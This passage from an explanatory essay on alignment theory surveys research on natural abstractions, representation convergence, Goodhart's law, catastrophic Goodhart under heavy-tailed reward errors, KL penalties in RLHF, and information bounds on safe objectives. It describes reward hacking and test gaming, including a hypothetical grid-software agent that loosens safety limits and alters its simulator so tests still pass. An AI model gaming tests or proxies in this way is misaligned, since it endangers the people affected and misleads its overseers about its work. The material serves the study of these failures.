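In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a version of this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions. First, once its value is known, one part of the observations gives no further information about another. Second, its value can be worked out from either part alone. Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, for two separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Bob's variable has to meet only the first condition, which means it must contain all the information the two parts share. That information includes the value of Alice's variable, because either part is enough to work it out, so Bob's variable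 must determine Alice's. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no other kind of variable has this guarantee.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every observation, including very unusual ones. Another version covers variables that meet the conditions only approximately, but it limits only the average uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once Bob's is known. Suppose Bob's variable determines Alice's completely except at one value, which occurs once in a million cases and leaves two values of hers equally likely. The average uncertainty is then a millionth of a bit. That is negligible for communication, but a search over several million candidates will probably encounter the exception.

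Wentworth has another argument that would deal with the exceptions if it is sound. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. A rough indication is then enough to identify one, which would explain how people learn a word from a handful of examples. In the number game, there is no continuous range of ideas between "odd" and "prime", and the label on 9 would separate them. If the concept of a paperclip is similarly discrete, a learner that has the right idea about ordinary paperclips has the right idea about all of them.

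One commenter replied that Wentworth's examples support only the claim that short summaries help (the "useful abstraction hypothesis"), not the stronger claim that everyone arrives at the same ones (the "unique abstraction hypothesis"). Rival schools within one science divide up the same phenomena differently, although their members have very similar brains. Another commenter expected the hypothesis to work better for trees than for justice, because people's idea of justice depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

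### Measuring convergence

Most of the evidence comes from comparing how neural networks represent their inputs. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, and researchers check whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike in this respect as they become more capable, even when one handles pictures and the other text. In May 2026, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* called the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but acknowledged that researchers disagreed about what the networks were converging towards.

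Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence came from the measuring method. Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. This is itself a search for a high score, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to search, so their best match improves even if the networks have nothing in common. Networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers also look more alike on some measures. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the inputs, so that one network's representation of a cat was paired with the other's representation of a lorry, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not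 in how far apart the inputs were.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) presents evidence that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over layers, so overall convergence is still possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. If agreement is limited to neighbours, it gives little help with concept boundaries. Two networks could agree that a staple is the nearest thing to a paperclip and still disagree about whether it is close enough to count as one.

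Networks can agree for reasons other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random constants had a similarity score of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained networks have learned nothing, so any similarity between them must come from how people built them. The 0.864 may also partly reflect the measure, since Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates scores of this type. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that looked different. This suggests that the models had mostly learned which words appear together in their shared training text.

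### Agreement at the edges

Even if the networks converge on ordinary cases, they may share the same error. If two learners both settle on "all odd numbers" when the intended rule was "primes between 3 and 19", they agree about everything but are both wrong about 9. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with the disjunction problem, an old difficulty in philosophy. If something in a mind responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it might stand for "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might stand for "horse or cow on a dark night" and never be mistaken. Similarly, a unit that responds to paperclips and tangles might represent "paperclip" badly or "paperclip or tangle" perfectly. Finding a second network that responds the same way doesn't help to decide between the two.

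The most direct evidence comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials similar to their training data, the strong models had similar representations, while the weak models' representations differed. On molecules very unlike the training data, nearly all the models had similar representations that contained little information. By some global measures, the models agreed more closely on these unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials. But the paper plots errors for one model, and its energy predictions were worse for the unfamiliar molecules. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they are right about unfamiliar cases, since they may all lack the same information.

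This is evidence about particular models, and Wentworth could reply that they had not yet learned the natural concepts of chemistry. Better models may well learn them, and close agreement on typical cases would then be a good sign of agreement on unusual ones. Human concepts may pose a further difficulty, because sometimes there is no intended boundary to learn. Another commenter on Wentworth's project recalled that American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes then raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights over their land, and the law changed so that they couldn't. Before aeroplanes, learners could have studied the ordinary cases and agreed perfectly about what it meant to own a field, but none of them could have worked out the answer from those cases.

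## Theorems on selecting for a score that contains error

Several mathematicians have studied how much harm the errors in a learned concept do to a search, using one equation:

U = V + X

As before, U is the proxy and V is the true value. X is the error, which is positive when the proxy overrates a candidate. The equation U = V + X requires no assumptions, because X is defined as U − V. A search for high U is therefore partly a search for high V and partly a search for high X. The theorems concern which of the two it mostly finds.

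### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Suppose an item at auction is worth $10 to everybody, and each bidder bids an honest estimate of its value that is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* demonstrated the curse by experiment and reports that it gets worse when there are more bidders or when the value is more uncertain.

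Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate has the same problem, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that amount. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2. The curse doesn't depend on the errors being independent. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. So if every estimate is right on average, the highest one averages at least the best option's true value, and the chosen option can't be worth more than that.

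Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options with equally spaced true values. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by three, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The correction was itself a disappointment: a faulty simulation had led the original paper to give 0.22 in place of 0.54.)

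The curse is more serious when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose five options are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. On average, the highest estimate will be about 12 among the good options and about 96 among the bad ones. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate will pick a bad one about nine times in ten.

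Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what such options are usually worth. The ten true values in this example have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. A chooser using a normal prior with that mean and standard deviation lowers the estimate of 96 to about −3, because it is so noisy, but hardly changes an estimate of 12. The remedy works only if the chooser knows how noisy each estimate is. If the chooser believes that the errors in all ten estimates have a standard deviation of 2, the estimate of 96 falls only to 94, and the chooser still picks the bad option. A search over more options is also more likely to include one whose noise the chooser has underestimated.

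Yudkowsky combined this problem with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. An agent that has U as its goal may know U exactly and never be disappointed, because the error is the difference between U and what its designer wanted. An executive who overestimates an investment, by contrast, eventually sees the poor returns.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable whenever a proxy is inexact. Their other variants are causal, adversarial and extremal. In causal Goodhart, an action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher raises marks by rewriting them. In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals exploit the proxy. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect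 it.

Extremal Goodhart is the variant closest to the problem of concept boundaries. A search for extreme scores reaches cases unlike those in which the relation between proxy and goal was observed, and the relation no longer holds there. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of this failure.

One source of error is a model that is too simple. Suppose a dose *d* of fertiliser brings a benefit of d − d³/100, and the trials covered only doses from 0 to 2. The straight line U = d fits the trials to within 0.08, so an experimenter would have little reason to try a more complicated model. But the real benefit peaks at a dose of about 6. At a dose of 20, the line predicts a benefit of 20, but the real benefit is −60. The bent-wire formula failed in the same way, because it treated every extra bend as an improvement.

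The other cause is a change of regime, where the relation is different outside the familiar range. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they can handle, so the usual relation between the reading and the damage no longer holds in a severe storm, even if it was worked out carefully in ordinary weather. Molecular smiley faces are a similar case, because smiles indicate happiness only as a result of how human beings work, and no study of human beings would reveal what a smile indicates on an object with no feelings.

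More precise data from the familiar range might reveal the curve in the fertiliser example but would not help with a change of regime. Most theorems about U = V + X describe the regressional variant, in which the error X behaves like random noise.

### When harder selection keeps helping

Let V and X be independent, and let each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate turns up with a score of U = 6. It could have a true value of 6 and no error, or a true value of 0 and an error of 6, or anything in between. The probability of each combination is proportional to

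e^(−(V² + X²)/2)

For an even split, V² + X² is 9 + 9 = 18, whereas for either extreme it is 36. The even split is therefore e⁹, or about 8,000, times as likely as a score made up entirely of error. By symmetry the expected V is exactly 3. More generally, when both are normal and independent with an average of 0,

expected V = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. If the error had twice the standard deviation of the true value, a score of 6 would predict a V of only 1.2, but a higher score would still predict a higher V.

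A search that keeps the best of 1,000 candidates gets an average V of 2.3, and one that keeps the best of a million gets 3.4. The score overstates the winner's V in both cases, but the larger search still finds a better candidate on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the correlation between U and V among the top scorers falls to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. The score therefore gradually becomes useless for ranking the top scorers, even while their average V continues to rise.

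This result doesn't require the errors to be normal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a more general condition. Suppose V and X are independent, and V has a finite average but no upper limit. Suppose also that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t increases. Then the expected V of candidates that score above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

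Exponentially distributed errors just miss this condition, because the ratio is constant for them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that when the errors are exponential and V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, stricter selection raises the expected V up to a certain point and then has no further effect. If the errors are small, the expected V levels off close to 1.

### When harder selection stops helping

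In the next case, V is unchanged but X follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its graph looks much like a bell curve, but it has a power-law tail, so for large x the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x³. Doubling x then makes such an error only about eight times rarer, whereas under a normal distribution it would make the error millions of times rarer once x is moderately large.

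About one candidate in 7,000 now scores above 20. A candidate that scores exactly 20 is about 10⁸² times as likely to have an error near 20 and a true value near 0 as the reverse. The expected V for different scores is as follows.

| Score (U) | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the power-law error, a moderately high score is evidence of a high V, but a very high score is evidence of almost nothing except a large error. Above a score of about 3, the expected V falls as the score rises, approaching 0, the average for all candidates. The error's heavy tail causes this, not its standard deviation, which is about 1.7. A normal error with the same standard deviation would give an expected V of 5 at a score of 20.

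Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, and proved that it happens under three conditions, provided V and X are independent:

- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, meaning that the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x approaches twice the chance that one error exceeds x. A very large total then almost always comes from one very large error.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by a sufficient margin: for some p > 1, t^p times the chance that V exceeds t, divided by the chance that X exceeds t, goes to zero as t increases.

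"Catastrophic" is a strong word for an outcome that, measured by V, is no better or worse than picking a candidate at random. The result also depends on which tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang considered power laws for both V and X, and found that if V has the heavier tail, U remains an excellent guide, because the extreme scores then come from high V.

### What a KL penalty prevents

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a language model to write text that scores highly. Many of them add a penalty to keep the language model close to where it started. They maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If Q is the starting distribution of outputs and P is the new one, the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x, so the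 penalty is large if an output that was very rare at the start becomes common. The best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing outputs) multiplies each output's original probability by e^(U/β), where U is the output's score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the wire machine starts by making one tangle per million objects, and the rest are ordinary paperclips. The bent-wire formula scores the paperclips at 0.88 and the tangle at practically 1. With β = 0.02, the best policy makes 0.04% tangles. With β = 0.01 it makes 13%, and with β = 0.005 it makes more than 99.99%. The penalty can therefore keep a false positive rare, but only if the designer chooses β well, and the range of β between safety and failure may be narrow.

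In this example no tangle can score above 1. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail however strong it is. (A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential.) For any target score and any divergence limit above zero, some policy has an average score above the target and a divergence below the limit. They construct such a policy by making an extremely high score slightly more common. With the same power-law error as before, a policy could behave normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose outputs with errors above 10,000. Its average score would rise by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If it instead chose errors above a million, once in 100,000 outputs, the average score would rise by the same amount but the divergence would be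 only 0.0003 nats.

This trick doesn't work with light tails. To raise the average of a standard normal distribution by 15, a policy needs a divergence of at least 112.5 nats. Likewise, if V is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny divergence can't have an average V much above the starting level, so the enormous scores in the heavy-tailed case must come from error. A light lower tail would also keep the average V from falling far, so in that respect the penalty limits the harm.

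The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought that under an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, and V might rise too. They were more pessimistic about setting a fixed limit on the divergence. Once the average score is high, a system can raise it further by making its rare errors more extreme, and can stay within the limit by giving up quality elsewhere. Capping the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart but could create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

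They also proved that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the expected V under the best policy grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker.

To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and gave Starling another 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normal, while Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then used a gradient-based search to find sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama text, but was extremely improbable as Llama output. A policy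 that used it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

This is good evidence that ordinary sampling from these two models won't produce catastrophic Goodhart. It is weaker evidence about a determined search, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and the researchers could try only a tiny fraction of them. If errors are light-tailed and independent of V, then V should not fall as optimisation continues, but other researchers have seen gold reward fall in experiments with similar models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of V.

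### When harder selection does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that power-law errors can make the correlation between U and V negative among the top scorers. Suppose V lies between 0 and 1, and the selection threshold is far above 1. A candidate with low V needs a slightly larger error to pass the threshold than one with high V. Under a power law, the amount by which errors exceed a level tends to grow with that level, so among the candidates who pass, those with lower V tend to have higher U.

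They derived a rough rule for this setting. If ρ is the correlation between U and V over all candidates, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. With 0.99, it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on V having an upper limit. In one of their calculations, where V also had a power-law tail, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million, although the rule would have predicted harm at about one in 256.

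Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the possible outcomes by what happens to the expected V. Under the benign form, U and V become uncorrelated among the top scorers, but the expected V still rises to its maximum, as it does with two independent normal distributions. Under the weak form, the expected V stays below some level short of the maximum, as it does in the power-law column of the table above. Only the strong form is actively harmful in the limit: the expected V falls to its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more broadly, for any case where the correlation turns negative.)

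Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form makes the error depend on the true value. V follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so it is never negative, and candidates with a smaller V tend to have larger errors. In a simple version, the error for a candidate of true value V is 1 plus an exponentially distributed amount with an average of 1/V. The average V is about 0.01 among candidates that score above 100, compared with 1 among candidates picked at random. An agent searching for high scores therefore finds the candidates the proxy overrates most, which are nearly worthless. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that giving the error a lighter tail in this construction makes the average V of the selected candidates fall faster, although a lighter tail would have helped if the errors were independent of V.

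The expected V need not have a minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which stricter selection drives it towards minus infinity, although the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V. The only unusual feature is that the error has a heavier tail where V is lower. Checking the mean and variance of the errors separately for good and bad outcomes would not reveal the problem.

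### Hitting the limits of what is possible

Harm can also occur without any random error. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and starts out idle. An hour of the first task earns 3 proxy points and 1 point of true value. An hour of the second earns 1 proxy point and 2 points of true value. The agent increases its proxy score by the steepest route, adding three hours of the first task for every hour of the second. Proxy and true value rise together until it runs out of time, with 7.5 hours on the first task and 2.5 on the second, a proxy score of 25 and a true value of 12.5. The agent can then raise its proxy score only by moving hours from the second task to the first. When it has moved them all, the proxy score is 30 but the true value has fallen to 10.

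Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) showed in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the same geometry applies to reinforcement learning in general. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions for less. The possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a step in the proxy's direction improves both. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The same can happen at each further face. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes a harmful turn less likely.

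They tested this on small artificial problems, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees, with randomly chosen rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which shows that a proxy can cause harm without heavy tails or noise. That figure doesn't predict how often a learned concept would fail, because the problems and rewards were artificial.

The account also gives a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the ten-hour example, the angle is 45 degrees and the limit is about 2.2. The proxy score rises by 3.2 per unit at first but by only 1.4 once the agent starts moving hours between tasks, so the rule stops training at the corner, where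 the true value is 12.5. The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule gives no protection if the designer has underestimated the angle.

Karwowski and colleagues cite a result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that rules out finding a proxy that needs no stopping rule. In any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises it and lowers the true reward. The exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does and a proxy that treats them all alike. The geometry makes the result plausible, because if two directions differ at all, then from any point inside the solid some step goes up in one and down in the other. In the ten-hour example, moving one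 hour from the second task to the first gains 2 proxy points and loses 1 point of true value. A hackable proxy is not necessarily dangerous, however, since the harmful step may lie somewhere that training never goes.

### Errors that are not independent

Many of the results on tails assume that V and X are independent, so a candidate's true value gives no information about its error. A learned yes-or-no concept can't satisfy this assumption unless it is perfect. If V is 1 for real paperclips and 0 for everything else, and the classifier's score is between 0 and 1, the classifier can only underrate real paperclips and only overrate other things. Learned concepts also make their errors in particular regions, as the steel recogniser did with very small clips.

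If the error is not independent of V, light tails no longer guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the proxy is perfectly accurate for every candidate whose V is below −1 or above 1. For mediocre candidates, between −1 and 1, the proxy has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the error had the same distribution for every candidate, stricter selection would raise the expected V without limit. But here error never raises the scores of the very best candidates, so mediocre ones outnumber them among the highest scores. The expected V only approaches 1, which means that making the proxy more accurate for excellent candidates has made the search worse. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the mediocre candidates with the highest scores are mostly those with V close to 1.

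Some kinds of dependence between V and X do no harm. If the two are jointly normal, the expected V given U is a linear function of U, whatever their correlation. A proxy that is positively correlated with true value among ordinary candidates then remains useful however far the search goes. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved a version of this for cases where V varies more than X. But joint normality requires the relation seen in ordinary cases to continue unchanged into extreme ones, which may not hold for a learned concept.

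The theorem that V returns to its average at very high scores requires independence. Without it, V could end up above or below that average, depending on what the most overrated candidates are like. The geometric account and the theorem that a KL penalty can fail with heavy-tailed scores both hold without independence.

Some guarantees still hold, including the N × e limit on the chance of picking a false positive. For scores of any size, a penalty on chi-squared divergence prevents the failure that a KL penalty allows. Chi-squared divergence is the average of (P/Q − 1)² over the starting distribution Q, and the average error can't rise by more than the error's standard deviation under Q times the square root of the divergence. The policy that chose errors above 10,000 once in a thousand outputs had a KL divergence of only 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence is about 900,000. However, a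 penalty strict enough to exclude that policy also excludes most policies that would make a rare but excellent output common.

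## Theorems on how much information a safe objective needs

The theorems on U = V + X assume a given error X and show what happens when a search maximises U. Other theorists ask how much of the true value V a designer must capture in a proxy before an agent can safely maximise the proxy. The answer depends heavily on what they assume about V.

### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that the designer cares about. More of any attribute is always better, but all of them draw on one limited resource, and each has a minimum value. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends articles and videos care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety, and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of these four attributes,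 and because users have limited attention, the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, variety and well-being start at 7, and the floor is 0. V is then 16. As the agent moves resources towards revenue and engagement, V rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. When the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, variety and well-being are 0, and V is 14.1.

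The first theorem is that if the agent settles at the proxy's maximum, every omitted attribute is at its floor. The proof is by contradiction. If well-being were still above its floor, the agent could raise the proxy by lowering well-being slightly and using the freed resource for revenue, so the proxy couldn't have been at its maximum. In the steel example, the shared resource was metal and the omitted attribute was size.

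In this model, the agent drives any omitted attribute to its floor, even if the proxy includes 99 out of 100. An error in the weights is much less serious. For example, with two attributes, *x* and *y*, V = x + y and a resource limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the best possible V is 6.644. If the proxy overweights *x* by 10%, maximising it gives a V of 6.641. If the proxy omits *y* and the floor is 0, V falls to 4.25. A designer therefore needs to know what kind of mismatch a proxy has as well as how large it is.

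### How bad the result can be

The second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of V, however low, maximising the proxy brings V below that level and keeps it there if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example with *x* and *y*, lowering the floor of *y* from 0 to −100 lets the agent raise *x* by only 0.07, but the agent still lowers *y* to get that gain, and V ends up at about −96.

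Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for every incomplete proxy if and only if V and the resource limit satisfy a compactness condition. Roughly, the condition means that increasing or decreasing any attribute indefinitely must either break the resource limit or lower V without bound.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. First, it doesn't imply that maximising the proxy does any harm in the world as it is, because the floors may be high. With a floor of 0, an agent that starts at *x* = 2 and *y* = 2 raises *V* from 4 to 4.25 by giving up all of *y*. Second, compactness rules out any *V* with a lower limit, but proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

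Neth proposes two other conditions. "Minimal Balance" requires that every best possible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result, though it may still improve on the starting state. The stronger condition, "Actual Balance", requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start. The example meets this condition if it starts at x = 3 and y = 3, but not if it starts at x = 2 and y = 2. At the first starting point V is 6, and no state with y at 0 has a V above 4.25.

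Given the first theorem, assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Still, the condition gives designers a definite question to consider, namely whether the proxy omits anything so important that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing slightly less significant papers might be worthwhile if the department could publish more of them, but no number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance. The result holds only in the long run, because the model doesn't specify how fast the agent moves or what route it takes.

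Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can avoid the loss by changing the proxy as the agent works. At each stage, the proxy should contain the attributes where a unit of resource changes V the most and the least, while the agent holds the others constant. As Neth objects, this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on V, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

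### Counting the bits

A proxy can be imperfect without omitting an attribute. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a more general measure of how well a proxy matches V, which is the number of bits of information about V that it contains. They study objectives they call consequentialist, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns exactly how its environment works. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

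Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with two reference values. The contemporary value is what the best policy achieves when it is chosen without any information about the environment or V. A typical uninformed policy is an untrained neural network controlling a robot, and the robot falls over and lies there. The primordial value is what a fully informed agent achieves, measured by V, when it maximises a goal chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might make the world unrecognisable, so they expect this value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They set a safety threshold between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic.

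The other quantity is attainability. An outcome is a complete history of what happens. Its attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Any one exact history has very low attainability.

Let *t* be the safety threshold, *r* the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and *a* the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's performance is at least *t*, the proxy must contain at least

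(1/a) × [t log₂(t/r) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − r))]

bits of information about V. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability *t* and one that does so with probability *r*. For t = 0.5 and r = 0.001 it comes to 3.98 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits.

A simplified version of the problem explains both factors. Suppose every outcome is either safe (V = 1) or unsafe (V = 0), and one in a thousand is safe. Give each outcome a random label from 1 to a billion. The environment determines which label's outcomes are attainable, and the agent chooses the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. Because only one in a thousand is safe, picking a safe outcome for certain takes about 10 bits, and picking one that is safe half the time takes about 4. But the designer has to fix the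 proxy before knowing the label, so the proxy must rank a good outcome highest within each of the billion labels. Because the labels are independent, the bits needed for each one add up.

Four billion bits is only half a gigabyte, but a person who chooses between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion such choices. Ordinary text also contains information about what people value, and language models train on far more than half a gigabyte of it, although little of it concerns the strange outcomes that a powerful agent might reach. For an agent that writes and runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured *r* or *a* for a real system.

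### Why random behaviour is safe

In the simplified problem, only 0.1% of outcomes are safe, but a much larger share of policies may be safe, say 60%. An agent that picks a policy at random then does no harm 60% of the time. An agent with an unrelated goal picks the attainable outcome it ranks highest, which is safe only 0.1% of the time. Most policies do very little, so they lead to outcomes much like the present, whereas a competent agent can reach outcomes that nobody would reach by accident.

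Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it typed at random, its coworkers would reject its changes and the grid would run as before. A capable agent that aims to reduce outages and do well on simulated tests might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. It might then loosen the limits and alter the simulator so that the software still passes, which would make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designer could patch this fault, but as in the heroin story, there are too many others to list in advance.

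The model assumes that random behaviour is safe. This is reasonable for a robot on the floor or a programmer whose work somebody checks, but not for an agent already flying an aircraft. If random behaviour were as bad as pursuing a random goal, no threshold could lie between the two reference values, and the theorem would not apply.

### Goldilocks' law

The same model gives a more hopeful result for agents that optimise less. Marklund and colleagues start with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and let the agent shift towards those the proxy favours, with a KL penalty for moving too far. They prove that, for any amount of information above zero, there is some proxy containing no more than that amount, and some level of optimisation pressure, with which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may be better than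 others. They call this Goldilocks' law, since the best amount of pressure is neither too little nor too much.

Suppose one starting policy is worth 0.7 and another 0.5, and the designer can't tell which is which. Choosing at random gives 0.6 on average. A proxy that identifies the better policy 60% of the time contains only 0.03 bits of information about V, but an agent that uses it to choose between the two gets 0.62 on average. The agent with the kilogram of steel also did well until it made the clips too small.

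The law guarantees that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of optimisation pressure exist, but it doesn't identify them, and the improvement may be tiny. For a designer who already has a proxy, it shows only that moderate optimisation can sometimes help.

### Outcomes that have something in common

The least plausible assumption behind the bound is that the values of V at different outcomes are independent. A learner who finds out that one outcome is good then learns nothing about any other, even one that differs only in the position of a speck of dust. The learner in the number game that gave every rule equal weight had the same limitation. Real learners generalise, which is the purpose of teaching a concept by examples.

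Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version. They divide the outcomes into cells, known in advance, with V constant within each cell and independent across cells. The bound has the same form, but *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this attainability could still be extremely low. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is exactly as hard to reach as any one of its members.

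That seems too pessimistic. An agent that cannot produce one exact history of the world may still be able to produce another that differs only in ways nobody cares about. If a cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a billion, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand. With the same *t* and *r*, the bound falls from 4 billion bits to 4,000. If some cell were certain to be attainable, the bound would be 4 bits.

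Independence between cells is also doubtful. The description "wire with exactly three bends" rules out tangles with thirty, three hundred or three thousand bends, and takes only a few bits to state. If the designer's values have such regularities, a proxy may need far less information than either theorem suggests. However, a learner can generalise wrongly, as the bent-wire formula did. The theorems therefore show that a safe objective needs an enormous amount of information if V has no pattern that the learner could exploit. They don't show whether V has such a pattern or whether training would find the right one.

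The bound also depends on the designer fixing the proxy in advance. In the simplified problem, a designer who could wait to see which label came up would need about 4 bits instead of 4 billion. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent might keep learning what the designer wants as it works, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. That would help only if the designer could judge those outcomes correctly.

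### A revised definition of catastrophe

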